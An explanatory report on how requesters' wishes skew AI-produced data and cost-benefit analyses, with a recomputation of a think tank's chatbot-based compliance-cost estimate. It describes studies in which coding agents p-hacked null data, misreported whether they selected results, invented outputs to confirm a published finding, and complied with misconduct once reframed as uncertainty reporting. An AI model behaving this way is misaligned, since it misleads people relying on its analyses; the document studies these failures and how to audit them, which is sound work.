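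Most research has looked at blatant cases. Of the 70 papers that Ye and colleagues reviewed, 44 covered models that contradict a correct answer to agree with a user's mistake. Only 16 covered models that favor the user's opinion through framing, hedging, selective evidence or omission. Policy analyses are probably more exposed to this subtler bias, since they often have no single correct answer to contradict.

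Researchers can test whether a requester's wishes change a model's answer. Allen and Peterson (2026), in *Intelligence Without Integrity*, distinguish a model's ability to reach correct conclusions from its "integrity", meaning that its conclusions don't change when someone adds irrelevant cues about the desired outcome. Measuring integrity takes only two requests, identical except for the cue. If the answers differ systematically, the cue changed them, regardless of which answer is right.

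### Where a wish can enter an analysis

A specification is one complete choice of data, variables, formula and method. The requester's wishes can affect which specifications the model tries, which one it reports and how it words the result.

Suppose an opponent of the valve rule asks for an analysis. The model might test short valve lifetimes and high discount rates but never a cheaper valve. It might instead test a fair range and report only the 15-year lifetime, which turns the $9.5 million gain into a $2.2 million loss. Or it might report the gain and write that the rule "barely recovers its cost".

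Slanted wording is the easiest of these to catch, because a reader can compare the words with the number. Catching selective reporting requires a record of everything the model tried. Even a complete record won't include options the model never tried, such as the cheaper valve.

### Requests for a finding

A requester who favors neither side can still distort an analysis by wanting a result worth reporting. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, tested this with coding agents, language models that can read files, write programs and run them without supervision. They created datasets in which every true effect was zero and asked the agents for "one compelling, defensible finding".

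By the usual standard, a result is statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as strong no more than 5% of the time. An agent that chose its analysis before seeing the data should therefore have reported a significant result in about 5% of the datasets. Claude Opus 5.5 reported one in 54% of them, and GPT-6.1-Sol in 88%. The highest rate among the four agents tested was 98%.

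The number of tests behind such rates can be estimated with the same arithmetic as for the lobby that orders ten studies and publishes one. With independent tests, the chance of at least one false finding reaches 54% at about 15 tests and 88% at about 41. The agents' tests were probably not independent, so the real numbers may differ, but a coding agent can run 41 tests in minutes.

The agents' descriptions of their own work were unreliable. To measure selection in real data, Gunsilius and colleagues reran each agent on random parts of a dataset and recorded whether it chose its original analysis more often when the result looked good. On data about immigration and support for welfare, GPT-6-Luna explicitly tried to limit its search but was still 2.42 times as likely to choose its original analysis again when the result was significant. Other agents sometimes claimed not to have selected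 their results when they had. On data from a famous study of the minimum wage, GPT-6.1-Sol was almost twice as likely to choose its original analysis when the result looked favorable, but Claude Sonnet 5.5 chose the same specification every time.

Some agents also applied a standard correction for having run several tests. This didn't solve the problem, because the list of tests they corrected for depended on the data.

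Agents can also refuse to produce the result a requester wants. Asher and colleagues (2026) ran 640 sessions in which two coding agents reanalyzed four published political science studies that had found little or no effect. Balani and Panda (2026) summarize the results in *Reporting Under Pressure*. The agents' estimates stayed stable under ordinary instructions, and the agents rejected direct requests for significant results as scientific misconduct. But when a prompt presented searching through specifications as a way of reporting uncertainty, they searched systematically and produced inflated estimates. The inflation was greater in studies whose design left more choices open.

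The refusals therefore seem to depend on how the request sounds. "Make this significant" resembles cheating, while "one compelling, defensible finding" resembles what a supervisor might ask of a research assistant. The uncertainty prompt is harder to judge, because trying many specifications is a proper way to measure a result's uncertainty. The practice becomes misleading when somebody presents the most extreme result as the estimate, as a lobbyist could do after asking a model for "the upper end of the plausible benefits".

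### Pushing for support

The largest of these experiments varied how strongly the requester pushed for a result. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, had four language models test whether soccer referees give more red cards to darker-skinned players, whether AI assistance slows programmers down, and whether people who watch more television news have policy positions that fit their ideology more closely. The researchers fixed in advance the quantity that each analysis had to estimate.

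Each run used one of five instructions. One was neutral, one called the hypothesis implausible and one called it plausible. The other two told the model to look for specifications that supported the hypothesis, either within normal practice or more aggressively. The models completed 4,946 runs and had to state in each whether the data supported the hypothesis.

Analyses supported the hypothesis more often when the instructions pushed harder for it. The share of supporting analyses was 34 percentage points higher under the most aggressive instruction than under the most skeptical one in the television study, and 66 points higher in the programming study. Calling the hypothesis plausible instead of implausible made only a modest difference.

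An AI auditor read the full record of every run and rejected about a third of them for faults such as inventing outputs or estimating the wrong quantity. It rejected 23% of the runs with neutral instructions, 53% with the milder push and 57% with the stronger one. Pushing therefore produced many bad analyses that a careful check could find. It also changed the conclusions of the analyses that passed, which a reader would have no obvious reason to doubt.

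Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked most carefully under neutral instructions but was not the most resistant to pressure. The auditor rejected 5% of its neutral runs and 48% of its runs under the strongest pressure. For the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, the shares were 29% and 32%. This fits Allen and Peterson's view that ability and integrity are separate qualities, although the auditor was also Claude Sonnet 4.5 and may have judged its own work differently.

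### A belief without a push

In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave each agent a persona with a belief described in one short paragraph, for example that immigration weakens support for the welfare state. They told every agent to analyze the data rigorously and never asked for a particular result. Each agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and tried ten specifications in each of ten rounds. It could see all its earlier results, and it then chose one of the 100 specifications to report.

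For the immigration question, the researchers compared the agents with 42 human research teams that had used the same survey data and stated their own views on immigration. Both groups estimated how much support for welfare changes when the immigrant share of the population rises by one percentage point. On average, the estimates of pro-immigration and anti-immigration teams differed by 2.8 percentage points. The estimates of agents with opposite personas differed by 2.0 points, or 72% of the human gap. But the agents' estimates looked far more certain, as the gap in their Z statistics, which measure an estimate against its margin of error, was about nine times as large as the gap among the human teams.

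Agents with opposite personas also reached different conclusions about whether coffee is healthy, whether social media harms teenagers and whether the balance of gut bacteria affects body weight. When Miao and colleagues shuffled the immigration data to remove any real relationship, agents with opposite personas still reported opposite effects, though the gap was smaller.

The agents' beliefs influenced both their search and their choice of what to report. According to the records, agents with opposite beliefs got nearly the same results in the first round. Their results then drifted apart as each agent used its earlier results to decide what to try next, and the gap widened further when they chose what to report.

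One of the choices was how to measure immigration. Specifications that counted the immigrants living in a country mostly gave negative results, while those that counted new arrivals more often gave positive ones. Both measures are defensible. The odds of using new arrivals were 2.2 times as high for pro-immigration agents as for anti-immigration agents.

Two agents with opposite beliefs about immigration found nearly the same small negative effect. According to their notes, the anti-immigration agent took it as evidence, while the pro-immigration agent suspected that differences between countries had distorted the estimate and planned to adjust for them. This adjustment is good practice, and it didn't guarantee the agent its assigned answer, since in this dataset it made a positive result somewhat less likely. But only the agent whose belief conflicted with the result responded with more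 checking. This habit, which is familiar in people, makes an agent more likely to stop at a result that fits its belief.

Another AI system judged that 137 of the 160 reported analyses (86%) had no major methodological error, and the pass rate did not differ significantly between opposite beliefs. In a sample of 40 analyses, at least two of the three human reviewers with doctoral-level statistical training found no such error in 31. The AI and human reviewers saw a summary of the reported specification but not the other 99, so they could judge whether the analysis was sound but could not see that the agent had selected it.

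Each run took about 15 minutes and cost about $1.68, so a lobby could get ten analyses to choose from for about $17. Miao and colleagues propose a measure of how extreme a reported result is compared with the results of other possible analyses.

### Unchanged estimates and a new verdict

Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) found the problem at a later stage in another experiment with the same immigration data. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, they gave the data to two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code (running on Claude Opus 4.7) and OpenAI's Codex (running on GPT 5.5). The agents tested whether immigration reduces support for social policy, in 20 runs each under neutral instructions. Claude Code averaged 53 estimates per run and Codex averaged 18.

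When the prompt described a researcher with anti-immigration views, both agents changed some of their methods, but their overall estimates and verdicts stayed much the same. When the prompt explicitly told Claude Code to look for results that supported the hypothesis, the share of runs in which it declared the hypothesis supported rose from 10% to 90%, though the distribution of its estimates hardly changed.

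To get from dozens of estimates to one verdict, an analyst needs a decision rule, such as counting the hypothesis as supported if at least four of six estimates are negative and significant. Under pressure, Claude Code left the rule out of its plan rather than adopting a looser one, so it was free to decide after seeing the results.

Claude Code could conclude that immigration reduces support without changing its estimates. Under neutral instructions, about 19% of them, roughly 10 out of 53, were negative and significant. A report could cite only those ten, all correctly calculated, and a reader who checked every number would find no mistake unless the report also showed the other 43.

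Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues reported in an earlier draft, *AI Coding Agents Rival Human Methodological Diversity in Social Science*, that the same instruction had little effect on Codex. But in a different task, described in *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026), both agents, Codex included, gave in to a prompt that encouraged them to confirm a published result. They had correctly reported that they could not reproduce the analysis, but after the prompt they invented plausible outputs and filled the gaps with numbers copied from the original paper.

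Human researchers' conclusions also follow only partly from their estimates. Alizadeh and colleagues cite the original study of 73 human teams, in which the share of supportive test results explained about a third of the variation in the teams' written conclusions.

### Requests for harsh criticism

A requester may also want an analysis to fail. Balani and Panda tested this with fixed summaries of statistical results, so the model had no specifications to choose from and could distort only its interpretation. They wrote four summaries and four instructions, and collected 30 answers for each combination, 480 in total. An AI judge that knew the correct interpretation marked the answers. The table gives the share of answers whose main conclusion was wrong.

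| What the results showed | Neutral request | Request for honesty | Request to find significance | Request for harsh criticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A real effect | 0% | 0% | 3% | 97% |
| An apparent effect with another explanation | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Good evidence of no effect | 0% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| Too little data to tell | 3% | 13% | 100% | 70% |

Harsh criticism did the most damage where the evidence was good. The model left the numbers for the real effect unchanged but called the effect suspect, for instance because of the sample size or because the results were so uniform. Some of these doubts might be fair. The judge counted an answer as wrong only if the doubts had changed the model's conclusion about whether the effect was real.

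In most of the answers behind the 100% in the last row, the model refused to claim the positive effect that the requester wanted, but wrongly said that the study had credibly shown no effect, when it had too little data to show anything. The 100% is therefore not a sign of sycophancy. Perhaps the model overcorrected when the requester seemed too eager.

The model's conclusion stayed correct under every instruction when the summary reported that an apparent effect had failed a check, but not when a real effect had passed the same check. The model's tone changed much more often than its conclusions. Under the harsh instruction, at least 83% of the answers to each summary were more negative in tone than the evidence justified.

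The harsh answers are arguably not a fault, because the requester told the model to look only for weaknesses and to give no benefit of the doubt. The danger comes when somebody presents such an answer as a neutral assessment. In a dispute over the valve rule, each side could ask for harsh criticism of the other side's analysis and a balanced review of its own, and quote both answers accurately.

Models may also find too many faults without any such instruction. In *Beyond Sycophancy*, Furtmann and Gerard (2026) had models review descriptions of research methods. The models almost never gave false reassurance, even when the user claimed confidence or authority, but they often recommended revising sound passages. How often they did so depended on the company that made the model and on whether the researchers used the consumer product or the programming interface. An AI reviewer's objection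 is therefore a reason to examine the disputed point, but it doesn't establish that the analysis is flawed.

### Is a hint of belief enough?

The experiments disagree on how little it takes to change a result.

| Experiment | Effect of a stated belief | Effect of an explicit push |
|---|---|---|
| Miao and colleagues | Opposite beliefs led to opposite conclusions | Not tested |
| Alizadeh and colleagues | Methods changed, but overall estimates and verdicts did not | Claude Code's verdicts changed, but its estimates did not |
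| Bertran and colleagues | Modest | Support rose by 34 to 66 points from the most skeptical instruction to the strongest push |
| Asher and colleagues | Estimates stayed stable under ordinary instructions | Agents refused a direct request but complied when it was presented as uncertainty reporting |

The sharpest conflict is between the results of Miao and Alizadeh, whose teams used the same survey data, question and coding tool. The most important difference is probably what the agents had to report. Miao's agents chose one specification out of 100, so even a slight preference could decide the outcome. Alizadeh's agents reported dozens of estimates, so a preference that affects a few of them hardly changes the overall distribution.

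Miao's agents also worked in ten rounds and could react to their results after each one. The gap was close to zero in the first round, so an experiment with fewer rounds might have missed it. Alizadeh's agents wrote a plan first, which may have limited how much they reacted to their results, though Claude Code went beyond its plan in every run.

The two teams also made different comparisons. Miao compared opposite beliefs with each other, while Alizadeh compared an anti-immigration belief with neutral instructions. If opposite beliefs move the result equally far in opposite directions, Alizadeh's comparison would show only half the gap that Miao's would. It might show even less, because 71% of the specifications in Miao's experiment gave a negative effect anyway, so an agent that expected one had little reason to keep searching.

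Alizadeh tested newer models, which could explain part of the conflict. But Miao got similar gaps from Codex with GPT-5.4, so the effect was not limited to one company's model.

Bertran and colleagues may have found only a modest effect because they counted yes-or-no verdicts. A belief can move an estimate noticeably without changing the verdict from "not supported" to "supported". Their experiment also fixed the quantity to estimate, which removed one way of steering the analysis. That probably doesn't explain the modest result, because Miao also tried fixing the quantity and the gap remained.

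A belief probably matters most when a model sees many results and must choose one. This often happens in policy work, because a requester usually wants a single headline number. The 100 specifications in Miao's experiment are also fairly close to normal practice, since Claude Code produced 53 estimates per run without being told how many to try.

However, Miao and colleagues' prompts made the belief part of the agent's own character, whereas a requester who writes "I'm skeptical of this rule" only reveals a preference. Miao's results may therefore apply better to a prompt that gives the model a role, such as adviser to a business, than to a passing remark.

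Studies of human researchers disagree in the same way. Bertran and colleagues point out that researchers' beliefs were not strongly associated with their results in two studies with many teams, including the original immigration study. A later reanalysis of the immigration data found a strong association.

### Whether newer models do better

Developers have tried to reduce sycophancy, with some signs of progress. OpenAI reported that GPT-5, released in August 2025, included changes to reduce it. Anthropic found sycophancy in only 9% of conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance, according to a passage the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his blog in May 2026. The share was higher in conversations about relationships (25%) and spirituality (38%). The refusals in Asher's experiment and the rarity of false reassurance in Furtmann and Gerard's also suggest that recent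 models resist the cruder forms of pressure.

These findings don't show how much has changed, because none compares older and newer models on the same policy analysis. Success on one test may also not predict success on another. Ye and colleagues note that GPT-5 remained substantially sycophantic on a test of personal advice, and that Google's Gemini ranked as the most sycophantic model on one test and the least on another. In *The Yes-Bias in LLM Reasoning*, a later model, GPT 5.2, gave sycophantic answers to 36% of a set of invented math problems that contained contradictions.

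The newest evidence on data analysis is also the least encouraging. Agents running on some of the most capable models available in late 2026 reported significant findings in 54% to 98% of datasets with no real effects. Training a model not to agree with false statements may do little to stop it from choosing the best-looking of 40 defensible analyses, because no step in that process involves a false statement.

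### From data analysis to cost-benefit models

None of these experiments asked a model for a cost-benefit analysis, so applying their results to one is an inference. But there is good reason to expect the requester's wishes to matter at least as much there. In a statistical study, the data limit what an analyst can report, while a cost-benefit model often has many inputs, some with little data behind them. Asher and colleagues found more inflation in the studies that left more choices open, and a cost-benefit model usually leaves open both the formula and most of the inputs.

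Small shifts are enough. Suppose a model that wants to please a supporter of the valve rule makes four inputs 10% more favorable: the value of a life, the deaths in a major leak, the reduction in the yearly risk and the price of the valves. The first three multiply one another, so the net benefits become

$$59.5 \times 1.1^3 - 50 \times 0.9 \approx 34.2 \text{ million dollars}$$

For an opponent, the same shifts in the other direction give

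$$59.5 \times 0.9^3 - 50 \times 1.1 \approx -11.6 \text{ million dollars}$$

The results are $46 million apart, although no input differs from the original by more than 10%. A reviewer who checked each input separately would probably accept them all. To see the problem, the reviewer would have to notice that all four move the result in the same direction.

Some features of cost-benefit analysis could make it more resistant to the requester's wishes. Governments publish values for a life and for the discount rate, which leaves less room to adjust those inputs if the model uses the official figures. The verdict follows a fixed rule, that net benefits must be above zero. In Alizadeh's experiment, Claude Code's verdicts changed when it had no rule. A reader with a complete list of inputs can also change one and recalculate without statistical training.

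But the fixed rule covers only effects with a price. A model can calculate that keeping the marsh would mean a $2 million loss, then write for the marsh's supporters that the birds and the quiet "clearly outweigh" the loss and for the builders that these benefits "do not justify" it, without contradicting the calculation.

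## A published AI estimate recomputed

The American Enterprise Institute, whose economists found the wrong value in the tariff formula, has also published estimates made with language models. In *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, Rinehart (2025) told ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to act as compliance officers and estimate how many hours a company would need to comply with two California privacy rules and a federal reporting rule. He used their estimates to calculate costs of tens of billions of dollars. He stated most of his inputs, so readers can check the result.

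The easiest rule to check requires businesses to write a risk assessment before they use personal data in certain ways, such as selling it. It was still a proposal when Rinehart wrote. The final version took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025).

### From hours to dollars

The official inputs come from an economic study for the agency, *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment* (2024). Behnke, Chang and colleagues talked to people in the industry and estimated that the rule would take a business 120 hours of work in the first year and 15% to 30% of that, or 18 to 36 hours, in each later year.

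They priced an hour of labor at $56.40. This is the average of the hourly wages of office staff ($25.91), compliance officers ($42.67) and lawyers ($100.61), weighted equally because they couldn't tell how much of the work each group would do. At that wage, the first year costs a business $6,768.

California's privacy law covered an estimated 52,326 businesses, but nobody knew how many would have to assess risks. Behnke and colleagues calculated the first-year cost if 25%, 50% or 100% of them had to, and averaged the three results to get $207 million. This is the same as assuming that about 30,524 businesses would have to assess risks.

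Rinehart kept the wage and replaced the hours. Claude and Grok estimated 400 to 580 hours in the first year and 150 to 240 in each later year. ChatGPT estimated 90 to 250 hours and then 40 to 150. He preferred to assume that all 52,326 businesses would have to comply, and he added up ten years of costs at a 2% discount rate. If *w* is the wage, *N* the number of businesses, *h*₁ the hours in the first year and *h* the hours in each later year, the ten-year cost is

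$$w \times N \times \left(\frac{h_1}{1.02} + \sum_{t=2}^{10} \frac{h}{1.02^t}\right)$$

The later years have a combined weight of about 8.0. With the official inputs, the lower total is therefore

$$56.40 \times 30{,}524 \times \left(\frac{120}{1.02} + 18 \times 8.0\right) \approx 450 \text{ million dollars}$$

### Totals ten times too large

Rinehart's article gives $4.4 billion for that total. His other totals for the risk-assessment rule are too large by nearly the same factor.

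| Source of the hours | Businesses | Recomputed ten-year cost | Published ten-year cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official study | 30,524 (average of three scenarios) | $0.45 to $0.70 billion | $4.4 to $7 billion |
| Official study | 52,326 | $0.77 to $1.20 billion | $7.6 to $12.0 billion |
| Claude and Grok | 52,326 | $4.70 to $7.35 billion | $47.3 to $74.1 billion |

Discounting can't explain the difference. Without it, the official inputs give at most $207 million for the first year and $62 million for each of the other nine, or about $0.76 billion in total. Rinehart called 2% the federal rate, although the White House budget office had withdrawn it a month earlier. This hardly matters either, since the official range would be $0.38 to $0.57 billion at 7%.

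A reader could also have caught the problem by dividing $74.1 billion by 52,326 businesses, which gives $1.4 million each. But at $56.40 an hour, 580 hours cost about $33,000 and 240 hours about $13,500, so ten years of the models' highest estimates come to roughly $155,000 before discounting.

Official totals support the same conclusion. Behnke and colleagues expected the whole package of rules, including expensive cybersecurity audits, to cost an average of $1.0 billion a year for ten years. Based on the same study, Rinehart's totals for only two parts of that package add up to at least $22 billion. The California Privacy Protection Agency later estimated in its *Final Statement of Reasons* that risk assessments would cost $621 million over ten years, under a version of the rule that covers 2% fewer businesses and takes 10% fewer hours.

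The cause of the mismatch is unknown. A misplaced decimal point in a spreadsheet could produce it, and so could multiplying by ten years twice. The models' hours can't be the cause, because the totals based on official hours are wrong by the same factor. Rinehart also gives the official total for the second California rule, on automated decisions, as $18 to $28 billion, when it should be $1.8 to $2.8 billion. His first-year figures, which he took from the official study, are correct.

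AEI's page has no correction. Rinehart's repost of the article on the forum LessWrong, *How much might AI legislation cost in the U.S.?*, has the same totals.

### Where "10 times higher" comes from

Rinehart wrote that Claude and Grok projected costs "10 times higher" than California's own. This comparison survives the recalculation, because both sides of it were too large by the same factor. The corrected ratio is about 10.4, and it has two parts:

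$$\frac{4.70}{0.45} \approx \underbrace{1.7}_{\text{more businesses}} \times \underbrace{6.1}_{\text{more hours}}$$

The 1.7 comes from comparing a total for all 52,326 businesses with an average of three scenarios, not from AI. Rinehart made this comparison because he thought a rule meant for every business should have a cost estimate that covers every business. He gave the official total for all businesses in his next sentence, so a careful reader could make the fairer comparison. But someone who quotes only "10 times higher" will wrongly attribute the 1.7 to the models.

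The remaining factor of about six comes from the hours. Claude and Grok's estimates were three to five times the official figure for the first year and about seven to eight times for later years. Nearly four-fifths of the extra hours over the decade fall in those later years. The gap therefore depends more on whether a business needs 18 hours or 150 to keep an assessment up to date than on how long the first assessment takes.

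### Two meanings of compliance

The official 120 hours cover only the risk assessment work that the new rule added. Behnke and colleagues write that a complete assessment typically takes several employees months. They assumed that existing laws already required businesses to know what data they use and to consider the harm to consumers, so the added work was mostly organizing and recording that information.

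Claude and Grok's estimates of 400 to 580 hours equal 10 to 15 weeks of full-time work for one person. This fits the official description of a complete assessment quite well. The models may have estimated the whole job and the officials only the added part, so both could be right. In describing his request, Rinehart mentions the hours needed to comply but no baseline.

The official baseline is also open to challenge, because Behnke and colleagues assumed that every business already obeys existing laws. A company that has never considered how its data use might harm consumers would have much more than 120 hours of work to do. Economists normally attribute that cost to the older law, but the company would still have to pay it now, and its compliance officer would probably count it.

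So the gap in hours doesn't show that officials underestimated the cost of the rule. To show that, Rinehart would have needed to give the models a list of what existing law requires and ask only for the hours the rule adds.

### What the request left out

The role may also have raised the estimates. A compliance officer's job is to avoid violations, so a text written from that point of view is likely to include training, legal review and regular checks that a busy owner would skip. Experiments with assigned beliefs have shown that a role can change a model's results, though nobody has tested this one. Rerunning the request with the model as a small-business owner or a regulator would show how much the role affects the estimates.

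Many of the businesses may not have a compliance officer. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Economic and Fiscal Impact Statement* reports that between 6,915 and 27,659 of the 52,326 businesses are small. Rinehart's calculation multiplies one company's hours by all 52,326.

The models also had no records from companies that had done such assessments, although Europe's and Colorado's privacy laws already impose similar requirements. The models had to estimate the hours from whatever their training text contained about compliance work.

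The request also covered only costs. The same official form lists benefits of $282 billion over ten years and costs of $4.8 billion for the final package. Rinehart did not claim to have weighed costs against benefits, and wrote that the costs might be justified. But a total cost of $74 billion, presented without the benefits, looks like an argument against the rule.

The $282 billion estimate needs to be checked separately. It represents cybercrime losses that California businesses would avoid, including $111 billion in the tenth year alone. Behnke and colleagues cite FBI figures showing that US victims reported $37.4 billion in losses over the five years to 2023, or about $7.5 billion a year. Many victims never report a crime, and losses are growing, but the agency still expects one state's businesses to save about 15 times as much in the tenth year as victims nationwide reported losing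 in an average year.

### Did the models agree?

Rinehart concluded that the models "consistently predicted much higher compliance costs than the official sources". His figures support this for Claude but, at least in the first year, not for ChatGPT.

| First-year hours per company | Official | ChatGPT | Claude and Grok |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessments | 120 | 90 to 250 | 400 to 580 |
| Automated decisions | 240 to 360 | 80 to 300 | Claude 450 to 640, Grok 480 to 730 |
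| Federal reporting rule | 333 | 280 | Claude 1,140, Grok 380 |

ChatGPT's range for risk assessments includes the official figure. Its estimate for the federal rule is below the official one. Most of its range for the rule on automated decisions is also below the official figure. That rule requires companies to tell people when software makes important decisions about them and to let them opt out.

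The estimates agree better for later years. ChatGPT's estimate for risk assessments was 40 to 150 hours a year, compared with the official 18 to 36. With ChatGPT's hours, the rule would cost all 52,326 businesses a combined $1.2 to $4.3 billion over ten years. The bottom of that range is about equal to the top of the official range for the same businesses.

ChatGPT's estimates for automated decisions don't clearly differ from the official ones, even in the later years. ChatGPT's range is again 40 to 150 hours a year, and the official range is 36 to 108. Over ten years, with the same discounting, ChatGPT's range is 400 to 1,490 hours per business, which contains the official range of 520 to 1,220.

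The official figure for the federal rule is also fragile because the number of companies is uncertain. The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, wanted quarterly reports from companies with very advanced AI models or large computing clusters. It expected the survey to take 5,000 hours a year in total, and the number of companies to be "between zero and 15". Rinehart divided by 15 to get 333 hours each. With five companies the figure would be 1,000, close to Claude's estimate, which was supposedly three times the official one.

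Claude's and Grok's estimates were still well above the official hours for both California rules. Because models tend to share errors, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two compliance officers at different companies.

### How good the official estimates are

Rinehart's suspicion of official numbers is reasonable. GAO's *Paperwork Reduction Act* (2018), a report by the US Congress's auditors, examined 200 federal estimates of the time people spend on government forms. In 76 of them, agencies never converted the hours into dollars, and the White House budget office approved all 76. The auditors also found arithmetic errors that both the agencies and the budget office had missed. One estimate was too low by as much as $270 million, and another too high by more than 12 million hours. When agencies lacked data, they relied on professional judgment.

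Officials have made larger mistakes than a tenfold error in a think tank's article, without using language models, and those mistakes have survived official review. *A $42 Billion Error* (2018), from the American Action Forum, a center-right research group, describes a health-care reporting form whose official cost stood at nearly $42 billion until someone corrected it. The group also found a case in which officials had multiplied totals that they should have added. In a third case, the official cost of a health-insurance form rose from $5 million to $1.7 trillion while the hours needed to complete it fell, which works out to about $4 million an hour.

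California's study has weak points too. Behnke and colleagues based the hours for automated decisions on their "own understanding" of the added work, assuming four to six hours a day for 60 working days. In comments published by CalChamber (2024), the state's chamber of commerce, business critics called the costs "seriously understated", partly because the study counted only businesses with employees in California and left out tens of thousands of companies that sell there from other states. The agency's final form also lists the cost of a less strict alternative as $7.8 billion, $3 billion more than the rule itself, apparently because the agency updated the costs of the rule but not those of the alternative.

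Rinehart also acknowledged the limits of his method, calling all the estimates "heroic" and the models a "gut check" that couldn't replace traditional methods. He linked his data and his full conversations with the models, which is more than most people who publish such estimates do, so anyone can look for the source of the tenfold mismatch.

### The follow-up on AB 1018

Six months later, in *The Hidden Price Tag of California's AI Oversight Bill*, Rinehart (2025) used the method on AB 1018, which was still before the legislature. The bill would have regulated software that makes or assists important decisions about people, such as those about hiring, housing and health care. He summed up the March results more cautiously, writing that the models had usually been close to the official first-year figures but much higher for later years.

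Rinehart used four models for the new estimate, adding Google's Gemini, and had them supply more of the inputs. In March he had used the same wages for every model, but this time each model supplied its own. The lowest was Grok's, at $65 to $70 an hour, and the highest was Gemini's, at $150 to $250. Grok also listed the wages and shares of work behind its figure, but Rinehart pointed out that these give $79.50 an hour.

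Estimates of the ten-year cost per company ranged from $620,000 (Gemini's lowest, for a company that uses such software) to $8.3 million (Claude's highest, for a company that develops it). Part of this 13-fold difference reflects the different duties of users and developers.

The $8.3 million is hard to reconcile with the first-year figures. Rinehart reports that Claude's highest estimate of a developer's first-year cost was $132,000, and says the yearly burden would nearly double once outside audits began in 2030. If a developer paid twice $132,000 in each of the ten years, the discounted total would be about $2.4 million. To reach $8.3 million, later years would have to cost several times as much as the first.

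To get a total for the whole economy, Rinehart asked the models which industries the bill would cover. ChatGPT listed 65 types of business, Claude 92, Gemini 19 and Grok 30. He matched these types to state statistics and multiplied by the cost per company. He wrote that the total could reach "the billions to low trillions" even if only 5% of the businesses had to comply.

A rough check suggests that the upper end is implausible. Most of Rinehart's estimates were between $2 million and $6 million per company. At $4 million each, a total of $1 trillion would require 250,000 companies, almost five times as many as California's privacy law covers. If those 250,000 are 5% of the businesses in the affected industries, the industries contain five million businesses. Rinehart warned that his totals were sure to be higher than the actual impact because he had to match specific kinds of business to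 much broader categories. He put a shorter version of this warning next to the trillions in the article's third paragraph, but people who quote the figure can easily leave it out.

The estimate also applied only to the July 17, 2025 draft of the bill. Three days after the article appeared, the Office of Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan's *1018 Legislative Update* (2025) announced a pause until the following year for more talks with interested groups and the governor's office. Orange County Business Council's *Automated decision systems legislation reactivated* (2026) reports that amendments in August 2026 narrowed the bill substantially. The 2025 estimate therefore does not give the cost of the amended version. The California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker* reports that the bill then missed the deadline for passing the state senate and is now dead.

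### Steps for an audit

The same checks work on other published estimates, whether a person or a language model produced them.

1. Copy out the headline number and every input the author states, with its unit, year and source. Note which inputs came from a model.
2. Recalculate the headline from those inputs. If the result differs, try other discount rates and starting years before calling it an error.
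3. Divide the total by the number of people or companies affected, and ask whether one of them could plausibly pay or gain that much.
4. Look for an independent total, such as an official cost for the whole package that includes the measure.
5. Split any "times higher" into its factors, and check that both sides cover the same companies, years and duties.
6. Read the request to the model. Note the role it assigned, the baseline, the effects it asked about and the data it supplied.
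7. Compare each model's answers with the summary of them, including the answers that don't fit.
8. Check that the rule or bill still says what it said when the author made the estimate.
9. Find the input that moves the total most and look for real data on it. For California's rule, that means asking businesses how many hours they spend each year updating their risk assessments.

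## Testing an analysis against its alternatives

An estimate can pass every check on its arithmetic, sources and scope, and rest on defensible choices, yet still be the most favorable of fifty that its author could have published. A reader can't tell whether someone picked that combination of choices for its result without comparing the estimate with those that other defensible choices would have produced. A single report rarely includes these alternatives.

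### Sensitivity analysis and switching values

The simplest way to produce those alternatives is a sensitivity analysis. The analyst recalculates the formula over a range of values for each input and gets a range of results. This also gives each input's switching value, the point at which the verdict changes. The valve rule no longer passes if a statistical life is worth less than $8.4 million, if a major leak kills fewer than 34 people, if the valves cost more than $59.5 million, or if they last less than about 16 years. An analyst could truthfully write that the verdict holds despite a 15% error in any one input.

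A reader of that sentence wouldn't learn what happens when two inputs are wrong at once. The table varies both the lifetime of the valves and the yearly risk of a major leak without them. The valves halve that risk.

| Yearly risk without valves | Valves last 17 years | Valves last 20 years | Valves last 23 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8% | −$2.6 million | +$3.6 million | +$9.2 million |
| 2.0% | +$2.7 million | +$9.5 million | +$15.8 million |
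| 2.2% | +$7.9 million | +$15.5 million | +$22.4 million |

The rule still passes with either a shorter lifetime or a lower risk, but fails with both. The switching value of one input therefore depends on the others. For the rule to pass, the risk must be at least 1.7% if the valves last 20 years and at least 1.9% if they last 17.

When several inputs are wrong at once, even smaller errors can reverse the conclusion. This happens if the value of a life, the deaths in a leak, the cut in the risk and the price of the valves each shift by 4.3% against the rule.

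### Running every specification

In a multiverse analysis, the analyst lists the reasonable options at each decision, calculates the result for every combination of options, and reports all the results. A specification curve shows the same results sorted from lowest to highest, with a chart underneath marking the options behind each one.

In the valve example, five decisions had a second defensible option: the baseline, whether to count truck trips caused by false alarms, the value of a life ($5 million), the lifetime of the valves (15 years) and the discount rate (7%). Two options for each decision give 2⁵ = 32 specifications. The rule passes only in the specification that produced the $9.5 million headline figure.

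This is weaker evidence than it looks that somebody picked the specification for its result, because all five alternatives on the list count against the rule. If the second value of a life is instead the Transportation Department's current $14.2 million, and the second discount rate is the 2% from the withdrawn White House guidance, the rule passes in 17 of the 32 specifications. Both lists are defensible, so whoever chooses the list can largely decide the outcome.

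Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, criticize robustness checks because researchers can choose which ones to run and report. Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng (2026), in *ForkSCOPE*, cite a related criticism by Marco Del Giudice and Steven Gangestad, that most multiverse analyses include alternatives without justifying them. If one option is clearly better than another, including the worse one can make a solid result look fragile.

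A multiverse can also start from a published study. Bertran and colleagues gave AI analysts the documented method of one human team that had studied red cards in soccer, and let them make the choices the team hadn't described. The new estimates clustered around the team's own, so those choices had mattered little. A wide spread would have meant that the published description left out important choices.

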